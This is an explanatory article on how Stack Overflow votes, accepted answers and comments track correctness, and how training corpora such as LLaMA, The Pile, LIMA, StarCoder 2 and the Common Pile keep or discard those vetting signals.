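# What Happens to Votes, Accepted Answers, Code Review and Errata When Language Models Learn from Forums

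## How online communities check knowledge and how models are trained on it

Large language models are programs that learn to generate text from enormous collections of text that people wrote for one another. Much of the technical knowledge in those collections comes from online communities such as question-and-answer sites, forums and code repositories. Members of these communities check each other's work in public by voting on answers, pointing out mistakes, reviewing code before it goes into use and publishing corrections. Readers see the results of that checking beside the content and can adjust how much they trust it. A model learns only from the training text its developers make from the page, and that text often omits those results.

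Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has an unusually explicit system for checking knowledge. Co-founder Joel Spolsky announced the site in 2008 in *Stack Overflow Launches*, a post on Joel on Software. He complained that programmers looking for help had to dig through long discussions to find a few useful replies among the spam. He and Jeff Atwood wanted to combine questions and answers with voting and editing. Each question would appear once, several people would propose answers, and votes would move the best ones to the top.

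### The marks on one Stack Overflow page

Mukhin (2010) asked *How can I convert byte size into a human-readable format in Java?* and wanted code that would, for example, turn a file size of 1024 into "1 Kb". A copy of the page from November 2023 has 31 answers.

The number beside each post is its score, which is upvotes minus downvotes. The question has a score of 676. The top answer has 1486, the next four have 380, 85, 29 and 17, and the rest fall towards single digits. Skeet (2009), in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, hoped that even occasional visitors would learn to expect the best answers at the top and to distrust any with a negative score. He called this a reasonable rule of thumb that sometimes fails. Users need reputation points to vote. The software directory Tools.us.org, in *Stack Overflow Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, gave the thresholds in November 2026 as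 15 points for an upvote and 125 for a downvote. But voters don't have to run the code first, and a net score hides disagreement because ten upvotes and no downvotes give the same score as 110 upvotes and 100 downvotes.

The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which puts a coloured checkmark next to it. According to *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, a help page for Stack Overflow's workplace product, acceptance means only that the answer worked for the asker. Some askers never return to accept an answer, and others don't move the mark when a better one arrives. Stack Overflow's *Why can't I accept my own answer* (2008) described acceptance as an optional, informal thank-you and warned that the community might disagree with the asker's choice. An accepted answer is therefore something like a single test result from one person's setup. At launch, Stack Overflow placed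 the accepted answer above all the others. Most sites in the Stack Exchange network still pin it to the top, but Stack Overflow no longer does, according to the official FAQ on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network.

More detailed checking happens in comments and edits, as it did with the top answer on Mukhin's page. Lundblad, who wrote the answer, described its history in *The most copied StackOverflow snippet of all time is flawed!* (2019). The original code used logarithms to pick the unit, and it failed for values just below the start of the next unit. For 999,999 bytes it returned "1000.0 kB" instead of "1.0 MB". By then the answer had more than a thousand upvotes, and a search of GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, found thousands of occurrences of the function's name. All 22 answers then on the page had the same bug or a variation of it.

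In May 2014 a user pointed out in a comment that Lundblad's code gave "1000.0 kB" for 999,999, and asked how to handle it. The comment was under a different answer, whose score was still only 9 in 2023. For more than five years the page contained both the error and an accurate report of it, and the votes went overwhelmingly to the answer with the error.

Lundblad eventually replaced the code and put a note above it about the flaw. Spolsky had meant editing to work this way, so that when someone finds a bug in an answer, someone else can fix it in place. But an edit changes only that one post. Copies that people had already pasted into their own projects did not change, and further down Mukhin's page, an answer with a score of 11, adapted from Lundblad's original, still had the rounding error in 2023. The edit also kept the old votes, so the score of 1486 includes more than a thousand upvotes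 for code that is no longer there.

Each post shows its author's reputation, a running total of points, underneath. Stack Overflow calls it "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you" in *What is reputation?*, another help page for its workplace product. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points and acceptance earns 15, while a downvote takes 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter. Reputation belongs to the account, and how high it is can differ from how well an answer scores. The answer with a score of 380 came from a user with 3,817 points, while the one with a score of 29 came from a user with 292,901. Lundblad, whose first version had the bug, had 413,195 points by 2023.

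The date of an answer matters because software changes. Spolsky's launch post mentions an old forum message whose answer was exactly right for Windows 3.1 but no longer works. A July 2016 comment on Mukhin's page points to a new library that does the job, which readers could not have learned about from the 2010 answers. Because votes do not expire, an answer can keep a high score long after it has stopped being true.

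The meaning of the marks is also changing. Stack Overflow, for years the place for a "single right answer", opened opinion-based questions to all users on February 19, 2026 (Stack Overflow, 2026). A preview of its redesign from the same month listed wider access to voting and comments among its recent changes (Stack Overflow, 2026). A vote on a recommendation probably measures agreement more than whether the recommendation works, so an upvote from 2026 may be weaker evidence of correctness than one from 2010.

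### Code review, errata and retractions

Programmers who share a codebase usually review each other's changes before merging them. A reviewer reads the proposed change, asks for corrections, and then approves or rejects it. The discussion and approval stay on the review platform, while the code files contain only the result.

An erratum is an official correction that a publisher issues after the original text. In EU law, it is called a corrigendum. The correction often appears as a separate document, so the uncorrected original stays in circulation.

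A retraction goes further, in that the journal withdraws the paper because of honest error or misconduct and publishes a notice saying so. The paper normally stays online with a warning, but copies on other websites may not have one.

A vetting signal is a public mark that others have checked a piece of content, such as a vote, an accepted answer, a review approval, an erratum or a retraction notice. The result of the check can be good or bad, so a retraction counts as much as an approval. An author's reputation and a post's date help readers interpret these marks, but neither is evidence that anyone checked that particular post.

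### How a page becomes training text

A corpus is a collection of text prepared for training a model. To make one from a website, developers download its pages or a copy of its database, extract the text, and discard menus, advertisements and buttons. Scores and checkmarks are easy to lose in this step because they aren't part of the text people wrote.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of one exercise repeated across the whole corpus. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a run of tokens as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then looks up the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make that token a little more probable in the same context. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to make this quantity, the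 loss, as small as possible:

loss = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Every term in the loss concerns a token in the text. Suppose a corpus contains two answers from Mukhin's page, the corrected one with a score of 1486 and the faulty adaptation with 11, but leaves out the scores. If the scores had been swapped on the website, the corpus and every term of the loss would be the same, and the same training run would produce the same model. The model therefore cannot learn directly from scores that are left out of the text.

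Indirect traces of this checking can remain. Well-received answers may differ in style from poor ones, other pages may discuss them, and Lundblad's note about the bug is itself text. Repetition also leaves a trace, because a model trains more often on passages that many people have copied. This trace can mislead, since the version of Lundblad's snippet that spread through GitHub was the one with the error.

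Fine-tuning further trains a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as questions with good answers. Developers can use votes to choose the examples. If the model is still trained to predict the next token, the same limit applies, and the examples don't include the scores used to select them.

Flattening is the loss of information about how claims were vetted when content becomes training text, so that checked and unchecked claims look alike. How much flattening happens depends on what developers do with vetting signals, such as votes and accepted answers, which they can handle in four main ways.

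Developers can leave out the data on votes and accepted answers when they build a training corpus. Only the wording then distinguishes the 31 answers to Mukhin's question.

They can use it as a cut-off and keep only posts above some score. A cut-off of 10 would keep six of the answers on Mukhin's page, including the faulty adaptation, which scored 11. This removes some bad material, but the difference between a score of 11 and one of 1486 is lost among the six answers that remain.

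Developers can use vote scores to rank answers. They pair two answers to the same question and label the one with the higher score as better. Such pairs can train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people prefer. Developers use the reward model to steer another model's training. The pairs record which answer scored higher but, unless developers add weights, not by how much, so scores of 9 and 8 produce the same kind of pair as scores of 1486 and 8. The pairs also don't compare answers to different questions.

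Developers can also keep the signal as text, by writing the score or a word such as "accepted" into the document. The model can then learn from it as it does from any other tokens. If the score comes before an answer, the model learns what answers with that score tend to look like, whereas a score placed after the answer teaches the model to predict the score from the answer. Developers of different corpora have chosen differently among the four options, sometimes for data from the same website.

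### Calibration and resolution

Flattening causes problems when a model has to state how confident it is. Confidence has two properties that are easy to confuse, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time on claims it makes with 70% confidence. Resolution is how well the model's confidence separates claims that are likely to be true from claims that are not.

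If half of a set of answers are well checked and 90% correct, and the other half are unchecked and 50% correct, then 70% are correct overall. A model that cannot tell the two halves apart does best to assign 70% confidence to every answer. It is then perfectly calibrated but has zero resolution, so its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to rely on. A model with access to the vetting signal can assign 90% to the checked answers and 50% to the unchecked ones, which is also perfectly calibrated and much more useful for that decision.

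The Brier score puts a number on the difference. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for grading rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. In the form now usual for yes-or-no questions, it is the average squared distance between the stated probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

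Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible result. For the two models the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Answers | Confidence | Penalty if correct | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, without the signal | 70% | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 |
| Checked half, with the signal | 90% | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 |
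| Unchecked half, with the signal | 50% | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |

The second model's score is the average of its two halves, (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17, against 0.21 for the first.

In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the outcomes are. Both models have zero miscalibration and an uncertainty term of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's rate of correctness and the overall rate. For the second model this is 0.2² = 0.04, which is the whole difference between the two scores.

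Some miscalibration can be worth accepting for better resolution. A model that put 100% on the checked answers and 60% on the unchecked ones would be ten percentage points too confident on both groups, but it would still score 0.18, better than the calibrated model that treats all answers alike. A model that put 100% on every answer would have neither calibration nor resolution and would score worst of the three, at 0.30.

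Brier's own example has the same structure. It rained on 3 of 10 occasions, so a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best to give a 30% chance of rain each time. That scores 0.42 on Brier's original scale, which runs from 0 to 2, or 0.21 on today's scale. The ten actual forecasts varied with the occasion and scored 0.19 on the original scale. Brier also warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not prove that forecasts are useful, because the most useful forecasts are near 0% or 100%.

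The central question about language models trained on forums is whether a model's confidence can follow how well people checked a claim, when so many signs of that checking disappear before training. Even a model that made full use of votes and corrections would need people to keep producing them, and it is uncertain whether there will be enough newly checked text to learn from. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 969 in September 2026.

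## How well votes and accepted answers track correctness

How much a corpus loses without votes and checkmarks depends on how well they track correctness. A vote's value depends on how much more often people upvote correct answers than wrong ones. If people upvoted both equally often, scores would carry no information about correctness, and removing them would lose nothing.

### The evidence in five upvotes

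Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct before anyone votes, and a voter is 1.5 times as likely to upvote a correct answer as a wrong one. These numbers are only an illustration. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that the answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. The odds start at 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and by Bayes' theorem each independent upvote multiplies them by 1.5:

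odds after five independent upvotes = 1.5 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 11.4

chance of being correct = 11.4 / (1 + 11.4) ≈ 92%

Now suppose that only the first voter judged the answer and the other four copied that vote. Those four would have upvoted a wrong answer just as readily, so their votes don't change the odds:

odds after one real vote and four copies = 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

chance of being correct = 2.25 / (1 + 2.25) ≈ 69%

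The page shows a score of 5 in both cases, so treating the raw count as five separate judgments may overstate the evidence.

The overstatement becomes absurd at large scores. Lundblad's code for formatting file sizes had more than a thousand upvotes while it still contained the rounding bug. A thousand independent votes, each multiplying the odds that the code was correct by 1.5, would have raised them to about 10¹⁷⁶ to 1. Either most of those votes weren't independent, or the voters couldn't see the bug. When voters can't see an error, they upvote answers with and without it equally often, so the factor is 1 and a thousand votes leave the chance that the answer is correct at 60%.

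### Herding and position

Ordinary voting records can't show how much voters copy each other, since an answer may have many votes because it is good or because its early votes attracted more. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, separated the two explanations with a randomised experiment. Over five months, they altered ratings at random across 101,281 comments on a news site that, according to MIT News, works much like Reddit. Because the changes were random, the quality of the comments could not explain any later difference in their ratings.

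Raising a comment's rating made further positive ratings 32% more likely and increased final ratings by 25%. When the researchers lowered a rating, users corrected it, so herding mainly pushed scores up. Taylor (2013), in a *Science* paper on social influence bias, described this as path dependence, meaning that a final rating depends partly on which votes came first. The effect is much weaker than the wholesale copying in the calculation, and may be weaker still on Stack Overflow, where voters can run the code.

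The order of answers on a page also makes votes depend on each other. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, paid online workers to pick the most correct answer to questions from Stack Exchange's forum for English learners. Some workers saw the answers in random order without scores, and others saw them with invented scores, highest first. With eight answers on the page, workers who saw scores chose one from the top half 68% of the time, although the answers had been placed at random. Among answers in the same position, a higher score made no measurable difference. The invented scores seem to have influenced workers mostly by making them favor answers near the top of the list even more.

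The same researchers checked this against real votes, using a change in how Stack Exchange ordered answers with equal scores. In August 2009, the site switched from listing them oldest first to listing them in random order. The older of two tied answers was up to 30% more likely to get a vote when the old rule put it first. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. In normal use, votes move an answer up the page, and the higher position brings it more votes.

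### What acceptance adds

An asker who accepts an answer has often tried it, while a voter may not have. But askers also seem to rely more on superficial features. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. An answer's position on the page and its share of the words in all answers to the question were the best predictors of whether people chose it. Both mattered more to askers than to voters.

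In one dataset in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the accepted answer was the longest 63% of the time. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, an answer's total word count had a slightly negative effect once the model included its share of the words in all the answers. This suggests that taking up more of the screen than the other answers helps in itself, although observational data can't rule out that longer answers are also better.

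Askers also typically accept an answer within a day, according to *Features that Predict the Acceptability of Java and JavaScript Answers* (2021), which lists response time and the answerer's reputation among the strongest predictors of acceptance. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* reports that most comments on answers arrive after acceptance and that most are informative. Askers have therefore often chosen an answer before other users point out a problem with it.

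Voters then tend to follow the asker. In the 2016 data, they were more likely to vote for an answer after it was accepted than before. Gantayat, Dhoolia and colleagues (2015), in *The Synergy between Voting and Acceptance of Answers on StackOverflow*, studied all posts from the site's first six years. According to *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness* (2025), they found that acceptance drew votes away from alternatives that had similar or higher scores. When an accepted answer has a high score, some of those votes probably repeat the asker's opinion.

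Even so, votes and acceptance often favor different answers. Mondal, Rahman and Roy (2023), in *Do Subjectivity and Objectivity Always Agree?*, found that about 18% of accepted answers on Stack Overflow did not have the highest score on their page. If that count includes pages with only one answer, which has the highest score by default, the rate is higher on pages with several answers. *The Myopia of Crowds* reports a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2 between score and acceptance. The correlation may be low partly because scores differ between questions, since an accepted answer to an obscure question can have the highest score on its page with just 2.

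Burghardt and colleagues suggested that votes may be a better standard than acceptance, because voters relied less on shortcuts and had to earn some reputation before they could vote. Stack Overflow (2025) announced that it had extended voting to all users, including newcomers, through "free votes", so the advantage from the reputation requirement may be shrinking.

### Age, exposure and popular topics

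Vote totals are misleading when some answers have had more readers than others, even if voters judge independently. Earlier answers gain votes and acceptance just from being posted sooner, so *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) treats an answer's age as a confounder.

The calculation above left out readers who don't vote, though their not voting is also evidence. Suppose 3% of readers upvote a correct answer and 2% upvote a wrong one, which keeps the ratio at 1.5. What five upvotes imply about an answer's correctness then depends on how many people read it.

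| Readers | Upvotes expected if wrong | Upvotes expected if correct | Chance of being correct after exactly five upvotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 81% |
| 200 | 4 | 6 | 61% |
| 400 | 8 | 12 | 17% |

If 400 people have read an answer, five upvotes is a low count whether the answer is correct or not, and it is evidence against its being correct. Stack Overflow counts views for the whole question page, so nobody can tell from the view count how many people saw each answer.

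Topic popularity distorts comparisons between questions in the same way. A mediocre answer to a common beginner question can outscore an excellent answer about a rarely used library. Scores are therefore better for comparing answers to the same question than for comparing answers across the site, which is a weakness of any corpus that applies a single score cut-off to all answers.

### Errors that voters cannot see

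A short, simple answer gathers votes more easily because people can understand and try it quickly. But trying code mainly shows whether it works, and code with a security hole usually still works. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined Java code that handled tasks such as encryption and appeared in similar form in several places on Stack Overflow. They labelled an answer insecure if, for example, it used a broken encryption method or trusted any server without checking its identity.

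| | Secure answers | Insecure answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 785 | 644 |
| Mean score | 5 | 14 |
| Accepted | 297 (38%) | 239 (37%) |

A test that compares ranks instead of averages found no significant difference in score between secure and insecure answers (p = 0.97). Insecure answers had a much higher average score, but a few very popular posts probably account for that gap, so it is safer to conclude only that votes did not favour secure code. Acceptance also barely tracked security, since about 55% of both the accepted answers and all the answers were secure. In the terms of the earlier calculation, a checkmark multiplied the odds of an answer being secure by only 1.02.

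Users with high reputation may have been a little less likely to give insecure answers. Of 208 answers by users with at least 20,000 points, 34% were insecure, compared with 45% in the whole sample.

The worst category was SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, where 355 of 505 answers were insecure. Many programmers had asked how to get rid of a connection error, and a common answer was to switch off the check that caused it. The error disappears, so the asker has a reason to accept the answer, but the program will trust an impostor's server. Near-identical versions of one such piece of code appeared in 32 answers. Askers accepted 13 of these answers, and 25 of the 32 had no warning in the answer or the comments.

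These results come from a field in which most voters are not experts, and from duplicated code, which tends to get more views than other code. They don't show that mistakes that make a program crash have equally little effect on votes.

### Answers that were right when people voted

Some insecure answers were reasonable when written. Four of the 17 from 2008 and 2009 relied on TLS 1.0, whose weaknesses became widely known only a few years later. Voters may have been right to upvote them at the time.

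Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched comments for words like "deprecated" and "out of date" to find obsolete answers. The search found 52,177 answers, and a manual check of a sample showed that the method was right 75% of the time. Askers had accepted 44.1% of the answers. The researchers found no case in which an asker moved the checkmark to another answer after someone reported the problem.

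They also studied 669 confirmed obsolete answers by hand. Users updated the obsolete answer in 20.5% of cases and added a new answer in 6.3%, after an average of 118 days. In 44.8% of cases, a comment contained an updated solution, and often the correction stayed there. Of the obsolete answers, 63.8% still worked for people with older software. Whether such an answer is correct depends on the reader's software version, which a single score cannot reflect.

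In the full set, 58.4% of the answers received a complaint within 24 hours of posting, so they were probably obsolete from the start.

Searching comments finds only problems that someone reported, so it can't show how common obsolete answers are. Even for node.js, the worst-affected topic, reported cases made up just 0.36% of answers. Without relying on such reports, Zhang and colleagues studied 21,591 answers that mentioned RFCs, the numbered documents that set out internet standards. About half of the answers (10,793) cited RFCs that newer documents had replaced, and users had updated only 611 of these (5.7%).

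Spolsky had expected editing to prevent this. In the launch post on Joel on Software, he promised that once someone found a security bug in an answer, it "won't keep coming up in Google's results for years and years".

### Stack Overflow's changes to ranking

When Stack Overflow began a project on outdated answers in February 2021, it said that 13.8% of users in its satisfaction survey had named answer quality among their main frustrations. Users objected to deleting old answers, according to a progress report by Stack Overflow (2021). Their objection makes sense if most obsolete answers still help people with older systems.

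The company instead stopped pinning the accepted answer to the top of the page and sorted all answers by score, a change that users had requested since 2013, according to Meta Stack Exchange. The scores still included votes that the checkmark had already attracted.

Stack Overflow noted that years of accumulated upvotes could hide newer and possibly more accurate answers. In June 2022 it added a sorting option called Trending, which gives recent votes more weight and uses the ordinary score when there are no recent votes. Stack Overflow (2022) expected Trending to help most with fast-changing languages such as JavaScript, and less with stable ones such as C. Answers are still sorted by score by default.

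Stack Overflow's Trending sort addresses age but not herding, since recent voters also see earlier scores and a ranked list. In 2019, Burghardt and colleagues proposed a different approach, showing new answers in random order without scores until enough people had voted. Stack Overflow's changes affect only the order of answers, so a developer who downloads the scores still gets the old totals.

### What a high score supports

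Votes partly reflect judgments about quality. In the 2019 experiment, once the effect of position was averaged out, largely the same answers were popular whether workers saw two or eight. The correlation was 0.58 without scores and 0.74 with them. Since the answers' positions varied at random, the workers must have been responding partly to the text.

Askers seem to exercise some judgment too. In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) compared the years before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, people who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers, and their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's. Askers accepted a smaller share of these answers than before, and a larger share of those from experienced answerers. This fits the idea that askers can recognise better answers,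 though they may also have been responding to the reputation shown beside each name.

None of these studies tested a random sample of programming answers to see how much more often the higher-scored ones work, so we have no measured value to replace the illustrative ratio of 1.5. The real ratio probably varies widely. It should be highest for mistakes that show up as soon as someone runs the code, and it was close to 1 for the security flaws in Chen's sample.

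A high score is good evidence that many people saw an answer and found it useful at the time. An answer that scores well above others of about the same age on the same page is usually the sensible one to try first, although herding and page position may have widened the gap. A lead of a few votes means much less, and so does a higher score than an answer to a different question. For security, unusual inputs or recent software versions, checking the comments and dates and testing the code is better than relying on the score.

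## What training corpora did with Stack Exchange and Reddit votes

Developers can get Stack Overflow's votes without scraping web pages, because Stack Exchange has long released copies of its databases, known as dumps. *A Hybrid LTR-based System via Social Context Embedding for Recommending Solutions* (2026) describes a Stack Overflow dump from March 2019, split into eight files and about 70 gigabytes when compressed. The posts file includes each post's score. Comments, individual votes and earlier versions of posts are in separate files, so a developer who reads only the posts file misses them.

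Developers have made very different training texts from this material. An invented thread illustrates the differences. In 2011 someone asks, "How do I measure how long a Python function takes to run?"

| Post | Score | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, ten minutes later | 412 | Call time.clock() before and after the function and subtract. |
| Answer, an hour later | −2 | Read datetime.now().second before and after and subtract. |
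| Answer, the next day, accepted | 37 | Use the timeit module. |
| Comment on the first answer, 2019 | none | Python 3.8 removed time.clock(). Use time.perf_counter() instead. |

The first answer was reasonable in 2011 but no longer works. The second answer was always wrong, because the seconds reset to zero every minute.

### Sorting answers by score

Meta's developers used a simple recipe for their first LLaMA model. According to *LLaMA* (2023), they took the 28 largest Stack Exchange sites, removed the HTML tags and sorted the answers from highest to lowest score. *RedPajama* (2024) describes an open reconstruction of the same corpus that also ordered answers by score. The invented thread becomes:

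> How do I measure how long a Python function takes to run?
>
> Call time.clock() before and after the function and subtract.
>
> Use the timeit module.
>
> Read datetime.now().second before and after and subtract.

The text preserves the order of the answers by score, but not the scores or which answer was accepted. If the top two answers swapped scores, their order would change. But if the first answer had a score of 38 instead of 412, or the checkmark moved to another answer, the text would be identical.

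The order can still influence what a model writes. The text right after a question is always its highest-scoring answer, so a model that learns to continue questions learns mostly from well-received answers. However, a question's only answer also comes first, even with a score of 0, so position alone doesn't indicate whether an answer beat thirty others or none.

### Keeping only answers above a cut-off

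The Pile, an open corpus from 2020, kept up to three answers per question, each with a score of at least three, and left out the scores. In the invented thread, these rules remove the answer scored −2 and keep the other two.

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *YuLan*, described a similar recipe for a 12-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China. They kept answers with a score of four or more, put the accepted answer first, sorted the rest by score and stopped at five answers per question. The result is:

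> How do I measure how long a Python function takes to run?
>
> Use the timeit module.
>
> Call time.clock() before and after the function and subtract.

The answer that still works happens to come first, but the text would be the same if the two answers swapped scores, because acceptance overrides the vote.

The YuLan team looked at how scores were distributed and read random answers at each score level before choosing the cut-off. Their description gives the range of scores as 0 to 10, but scores in the dump can be negative and have no upper limit. If they rescaled the scores first, a cut-off of four does not mean four net upvotes.

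For the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, Zhu and colleagues also considered the author's standing when selecting answers. They added up each user's upvotes, thanks, bookmarks and followers, and kept well-upvoted answers by users whose total was above a threshold. This favours established authors, whether or not anyone checked the particular answer.

A stricter cut-off appears in a fine-tuning dataset. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a LLaMA model on only 1,000 examples, 400 of them from Stack Exchange. From each site they took high-scoring questions that made sense from the title alone, and kept the top answer if it scored at least 10. If the answers in the invented thread were long enough to qualify, the model would see the question and one answer:

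> How do I measure how long a Python function takes to run?
>
> Call time.clock() before and after the function and subtract.

The working answer is gone, and so is any sign that people disagreed.

To make the text sound like an AI assistant, the researchers also removed answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, used words like "I" or "my", or referred to other answers. But people often report their own checks in the first person, for example "I ran this on Python 3.8 and got an error", and corrections often mention another answer. The filter therefore probably removed some evidence of checking in the text itself.

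To test the filters, Zhou and colleagues trained one small model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of both models' responses from 1 to 6, and the model trained on filtered data averaged half a point higher. The comparison doesn't show how much the votes contributed, because the filtered examples were also selected for length and style. The grades also measured helpfulness, not accuracy.

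A fixed cut-off is also stricter on some sites than on others. In a filtered sample in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023), answers averaged 9.5 upvotes on Stack Overflow and 5.1 on the mathematics site. A minimum of 10 upvotes is close to the average on Stack Overflow but about twice the average on the mathematics site.

### StarCoder 2 kept the scores as text

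The developers of StarCoder 2, a family of open code models from 2024, wrote the votes into the training text. They put the answers in random order, added each answer's score after it and labelled the accepted one. One possible version of the invented thread, without the markers that separate posts, is:

> How do I measure how long a Python function takes to run?
>
> Read datetime.now().second before and after and subtract.
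> Upvotes: -2
>
> Call time.clock() before and after the function and subtract.
> Upvotes: 412
>
> Use the timeit module.
> Upvotes: 37 [selected answer]

Here any change to a score or to the checkmark changes the text. For the second answer, the training loss includes this extra term:

−log p("412" | the question and the text up to that point)

To make this term small, the model has to learn which answers tend to get many votes. A user could in principle give the model an answer and see what score it predicts. This format helps the model less directly with writing good answers, because the model generates each answer before its score.

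StarCoder 2's other filters had little to do with correctness. The developers dropped questions with fewer than three answers, which removes a question with one tested, accepted answer but keeps a popular question with three bad ones. They also found that format errors in the dump had attached many answers to the wrong questions. To clean these up, they had the language model Llama 2 rate 20,000 question-answer pairs. They used the 10,000 highest-rated pairs as good examples and made bad examples by randomly pairing the remaining answers with other questions.

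A classifier trained this way mostly learns whether an answer belongs to its question. The obsolete answer about time.clock() is on topic, so it would probably pass, as would the answer with a score of −2. The developers averaged the classifier's results over each question's answers, so they kept or removed whole threads. They ended up with 11.4 million questions and more than 10 billion tokens.

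They also replaced usernames with numbered placeholders to protect privacy. The training data therefore doesn't show whether an answer comes from someone with a long record on the site, which readers of the website can see.

### The Common Pile kept the comments

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, presented an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text from 30 sources. Each Stack Exchange document contains a question, its comments, its answers and the comments on each answer. The accepted answer comes first, and the others follow in order of votes:

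> How do I measure how long a Python function takes to run?
>
> Use the timeit module.
>
> Call time.clock() before and after the function and subtract.
>
> Python 3.8 removed time.clock(). Use time.perf_counter() instead.
>
> Read datetime.now().second before and after and subtract.

The recipe uses the votes only to order the answers, so the size of the gap between scores of 412 and −2 is lost. But the correction stays right after the answer it corrects, and the model can learn from it like any other text.

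Keeping comments may matter more than exactly how a corpus treats votes. Many of the obsolete answers that Zhang and colleagues studied had a fix in a comment, and a corpus without comments would include the answer without the fix. The descriptions of the Stack Exchange data for LLaMA, YuLan and StarCoder 2 mention only questions and answers.

Even with the comment included, the model trains on every word of the obsolete answer. In a real thread, the answer may be several paragraphs long and the correction only one sentence. Someone who asks how to time a function may therefore still be told to use time.clock(), particularly if the model has also seen many old tutorials that use it.

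Kandpal and colleagues say that putting the accepted answer first follows the display order on Stack Exchange, but Stack Overflow had already stopped showing it first.

Getting the data has also become harder. Stack Exchange stopped uploading its dumps to the Internet Archive in July 2024 and now gives logged-in users a download link for each site. Kandpal and colleagues found that the new dumps lacked many questions still on the sites, so they combined copies uploaded by users in December 2024 with the last official dumps.

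### Reddit karma as a filter for web pages

OpenAI used votes to choose which web pages to include in WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, describes WebText as a dataset of millions of web pages. OpenAI collected links to these pages from Reddit, where users vote on each other's posts. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, OpenAI used links posted up to December 2017 with a score of at least 3.

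Reddit users voted on links, and the model trained on the pages they led to. If someone shared the invented thread and three people upvoted the link, the whole page could enter the corpus, including the answer with −2. OpenAI's explanation, reproduced on the GitHub page *gpt 2*, was that the votes indicated whether people found a link interesting, "whether educational or funny". OpenAI wanted something better than a random web page, and a joke could meet that standard as well as a tutorial.

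Zhou and colleagues had the same concern about Reddit, where witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes than informative ones, so they selected Reddit examples by hand. They took only the questions from one large question forum, to use as test prompts, because the top answers were not necessarily reliable.

### What happens to votes on a downloaded page

Methods for processing Stack Exchange dumps cover only part of what a model reads from Stack Overflow, because the same threads can appear again in web data, either from Stack Overflow itself or from sites that copied it. Developers extract those copies from web pages, without the dump's column of scores. Web data is also a much larger share of training text. Stack Exchange made up 2% of LLaMA's training mix, against 67% for English text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In YuLan, question-and-answer forums made up 1.5%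 and web pages 72.6%.

The extractor, the program that pulls the main text out of a page, can easily mistake the vote score and accepted mark for layout and drop them, because the score is a bare number in its own box and the mark is an icon. It may also drop comments, which makes sense on many news sites, where they add little to the article, but on Stack Overflow they often contain corrections.

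Cleaning rules may then remove a score that gets through the extractor. For web pages, YuLan's developers required text to end with proper punctuation, and "412" on its own line fails that test. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed lines that occurred more than six times in each batch of 30 million documents. This removes menus and cookie notices, and would almost certainly remove a line containing only a common number. If the number did remain, it would appear as an unlabeled "412" between two paragraphs, and the model would have to infer that it was a score.

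Corpora rarely keep enough information to restore the votes later. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) compared the metadata in ten corpora, including web addresses, dates, languages and document numbers. Votes were not among the fields. Some corpora, including The Pile and RedPajama, did not keep web addresses, so a researcher who finds a Stack Overflow answer there has to search for its text to learn its score.

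### Deduplication and agreement

Developers also remove duplicate documents, because too much repetition makes models worse and leads them to memorise passages. For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams (runs of 20 consecutive words or tokens). OpenAI removed repeated web addresses from WebText, so a page counted once no matter how many Reddit users had recommended it.

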